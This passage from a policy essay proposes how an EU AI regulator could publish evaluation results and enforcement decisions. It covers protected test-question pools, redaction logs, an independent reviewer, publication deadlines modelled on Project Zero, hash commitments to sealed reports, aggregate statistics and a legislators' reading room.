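As with bank stress tests, companies could use a detailed account of a test to game the next one. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that publishing test questions and publishing procedures have opposite effects on a test's validity. They recommend open procedures and a protected pool of live questions. Their model describes how well a single question distinguishes between the best AI models:

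*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

*d* is the question's power to tell models apart, *θ* is its difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. The function *φ* is largest when difficulty and ability are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't tell them apart. *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become to developers or their models. At 0.5 the question has lost half its power, and at 1 it is useless.

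The regulator could also use the formula to decide when to release old questions. Once models are far better than a question requires, *φ* is small and the question has little power left. The regulator could then publish it, unless doing so would help someone cause harm.

But publishing the method can also help developers tailor their models to the test. Esposito and Zhang's measure of predictability includes developers' efforts to suit a test's format or scoring rule. The regulator should therefore explain what it counts as a failure, but share the detailed scoring instructions only with other institutes and vary the format between tests. It will also need a steady supply of new questions. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the cost of new questions rises at an increasing rate as AI improves, because fewer people are expert enough to write them. This argument is theoretical, and the size of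 the effect will differ between tests.

### Decisions, redactions and an independent reviewer

The regulator should have a deadline for publishing the non-confidential version of a decision. It could publish the company's name, the breach and any penalty on the day it decides, much as the FDA now aims to publish refusal letters promptly. The full text, with redactions, could follow within 60 days.

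One risk is that a company will ask a court to stop publication. The regulator can still publish on time if it blacks out the disputed passages until the court rules, as EMA does. The main burden is lawyers' time. Officials running late for a deadline may also accept weak claims of secrecy to avoid an argument.

A redaction log makes that easier to spot by describing everything the regulator or the company has removed. One line might read: "Redaction 14. Four lines on how Tern's filter recognises requests about pathogens. Reason: misuse. We will reconsider on 1 September." The company could do much of the work, because the Commission can already demand a short description of each redaction in open proceedings.

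Some descriptions will be too vague to be useful ("commercially sensitive technical information"), and a very precise one could reveal the secret. A log also cannot list evidence that was never included in the report. As a partial solution, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the company publish a summary of the audit with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An auditor who has read everything can object to an omission that readers would never notice.

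Someone outside the case team should decide disputed redactions, since investigators may accept a company's redactions to keep it cooperative. In EU competition cases, a hearing officer independent of the investigators rules on disputes over business secrets. An AI regulator's reviewer would need a short deadline, perhaps ten working days.

Finding advisers with no ties to the industry would be hard. The AI Office has begun work on the related problem of assessing external evaluators' skills and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed how to score both. Evaluators should be free from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, and the same test could apply to the reviewer's advisers.

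The reviewer should publish a short reason for each ruling, so that outsiders can see whether the rulings lean towards secrecy.

### Delaying a report

Project Zero's deadlines show how to delay publication without letting the company choose the date. A software maker has 90 days to fix a flaw. If it does, users get another 30 days to install the fix before the details are published. Publication is the default, so a company cannot postpone it by doing nothing.

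Misuse is a stronger objection for AI than for most software. Halvorsen might have to retrain Tern to fix a safeguard, which could take longer than 90 days, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The reviewer should therefore be able to extend the deadline. Each extension should appear on the case register with its reason and a new date, because a series of unannounced extensions would amount to permanent secrecy.

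In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of an evaluator's findings, but not of the review's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to volunteer. Charnock and colleagues prefer a guarantee that developers cannot block findings, and a regulator that can order access does not need to offer the exit clause.

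They also recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that developers state which recommendations they will adopt and report on their progress. Publishing every quarter would also keep investors from treating the mere appearance of a regulator's report as bad news.

### Sealing a report with a hash

While a report waits for publication, the company may press for changes. The regulator could publish a cryptographic commitment to the report in the meantime, so that outsiders can check later whether the text changed. The commitment uses a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text.

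The regulator would take four steps with its report on Tern:

1. It finishes the report before Halvorsen sees it and adds a long random number to the file.
2. It calculates the hash and publishes it with the date and the planned release date.
3. Halvorsen comments, and the regulator corrects any mistakes in a second version.
4. On the release date, it publishes both versions and the random number. Anyone can calculate the hash of the first version and compare it with the published one.

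The random number prevents guessing. If the file contained only the failure rate as a whole number, someone could hash every figure from 0% to 100% and see which matched.

Anthropic uses this method for software flaws that its Claude models have found, listing hashes for findings it has reported or plans to report to the software's maintainers. *About this dashboard* explains that readers can later download the original record and check it. If an outside security firm revises a flaw's severity rating, the page shows the new rating, marked as revised, beside the sealed one. A regulator could correct its reports the same way.

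A report with one blacked-out line no longer matches the hash of the original. The regulator can avoid this problem by hashing each paragraph separately, together with its own random number. Readers can then check each paragraph that the regulator releases in full against its hash, while the other paragraphs stay secret.

Publishing a hash costs almost nothing, but it gives almost no protection against a determined cheat. A hash can show that a report has not changed, but not that it was accurate in the first place. A dishonest regulator could also publish hashes of two different reports and release only the more favorable one, or release neither. Each hash should therefore have a case number and a release date for the report, so that readers can tell if a report is missing.

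### Statistics and a reading room

Aggregate statistics can cover cases that a regulator cannot yet discuss. Every quarter, it could publish the number of requests, evaluations, breaches and closures, and the number of secrecy claims it received and rejected. Officials could compile these figures in a few hours. For sensitive quantities, ratios may be enough. In a discussion of models that companies use internally, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish scaled or high-level figures when exact amounts of computing power would reveal their strategy.

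There are so few frontier developers that even a total can identify one of them, as in California's incident summaries. Totals also don't resolve the doubt about individual models, as with the 53% figure.

Legislators could check the unpublished material in a confidential reading room. They would see the full reports, the redaction log and the list of evaluations under way, accompanied by a technical adviser. This would extend the confidentiality ring, which serves the defence, to legislators. The European Commission can already require members of a ring to read some or all of a case file at its premises.

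The room would cost much less than vetting staff and preparing the files. Members could not repeat what they read, but they could sign a one-sentence public statement on whether the regulator's summary was fair, like the auditor's statement proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Opposition members should be able to sign a different statement.

### What EU law already allows

The Commission's announcements about online platforms suggest that it could start publishing most of this without a new law. But because the practice would be voluntary, the Commission could suspend it, as EMA did, and outsiders could not enforce it in court.

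| Mechanism | What the Commission can probably do now | What would need legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Case register | Publish one voluntarily | A duty to list every case, including those at the request stage |
| Non-confidential decisions | Publish them and set a deadline for companies to identify secrets | A publication deadline that binds the Commission |
| Redaction log | Demand a description of each redaction in open proceedings | The same power over material obtained before proceedings open |
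| Delayed release | Set release dates for its own reports | A duty to publish when the date arrives |
| Aggregate statistics | Publish them | A duty to publish them regularly |
| Independent reviewer | Appoint a hearing officer | An outside body whose rulings bind the Commission |
| Reading room | Agree access with the Parliament | A right of access that the Commission cannot refuse |
| Hash of a report | Publish it | A duty to seal every report |

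No court is known to have ruled on any of these points under the AI Act. A company could argue that Article 78 protects even the fact that it received a request. That argument would be weakest against publishing the statistics and the hash, since neither has to reveal anything about a company.

The Act requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it, so the Commission might not be able to keep Halvorsen's documents for years just to publish them later. It should plan to release its own report instead, with enough detail to make sense without the documents.

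*Article 101* of the Act also requires the European Commission to report information about fines, "as appropriate", to the AI Board, which represents the member states. It doesn't require the Commission to publish this information, but lawmakers could add that duty, as they did for platforms.

Several current proposals would give the AI Office more evidence but would not settle what it should publish. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. She wants her list of judgement calls to form part of the next revision of the Code of Practice, which would be quicker than amending the Act. But the Code sets out what companies should do, so revising it would not oblige the Commission to publish anything.
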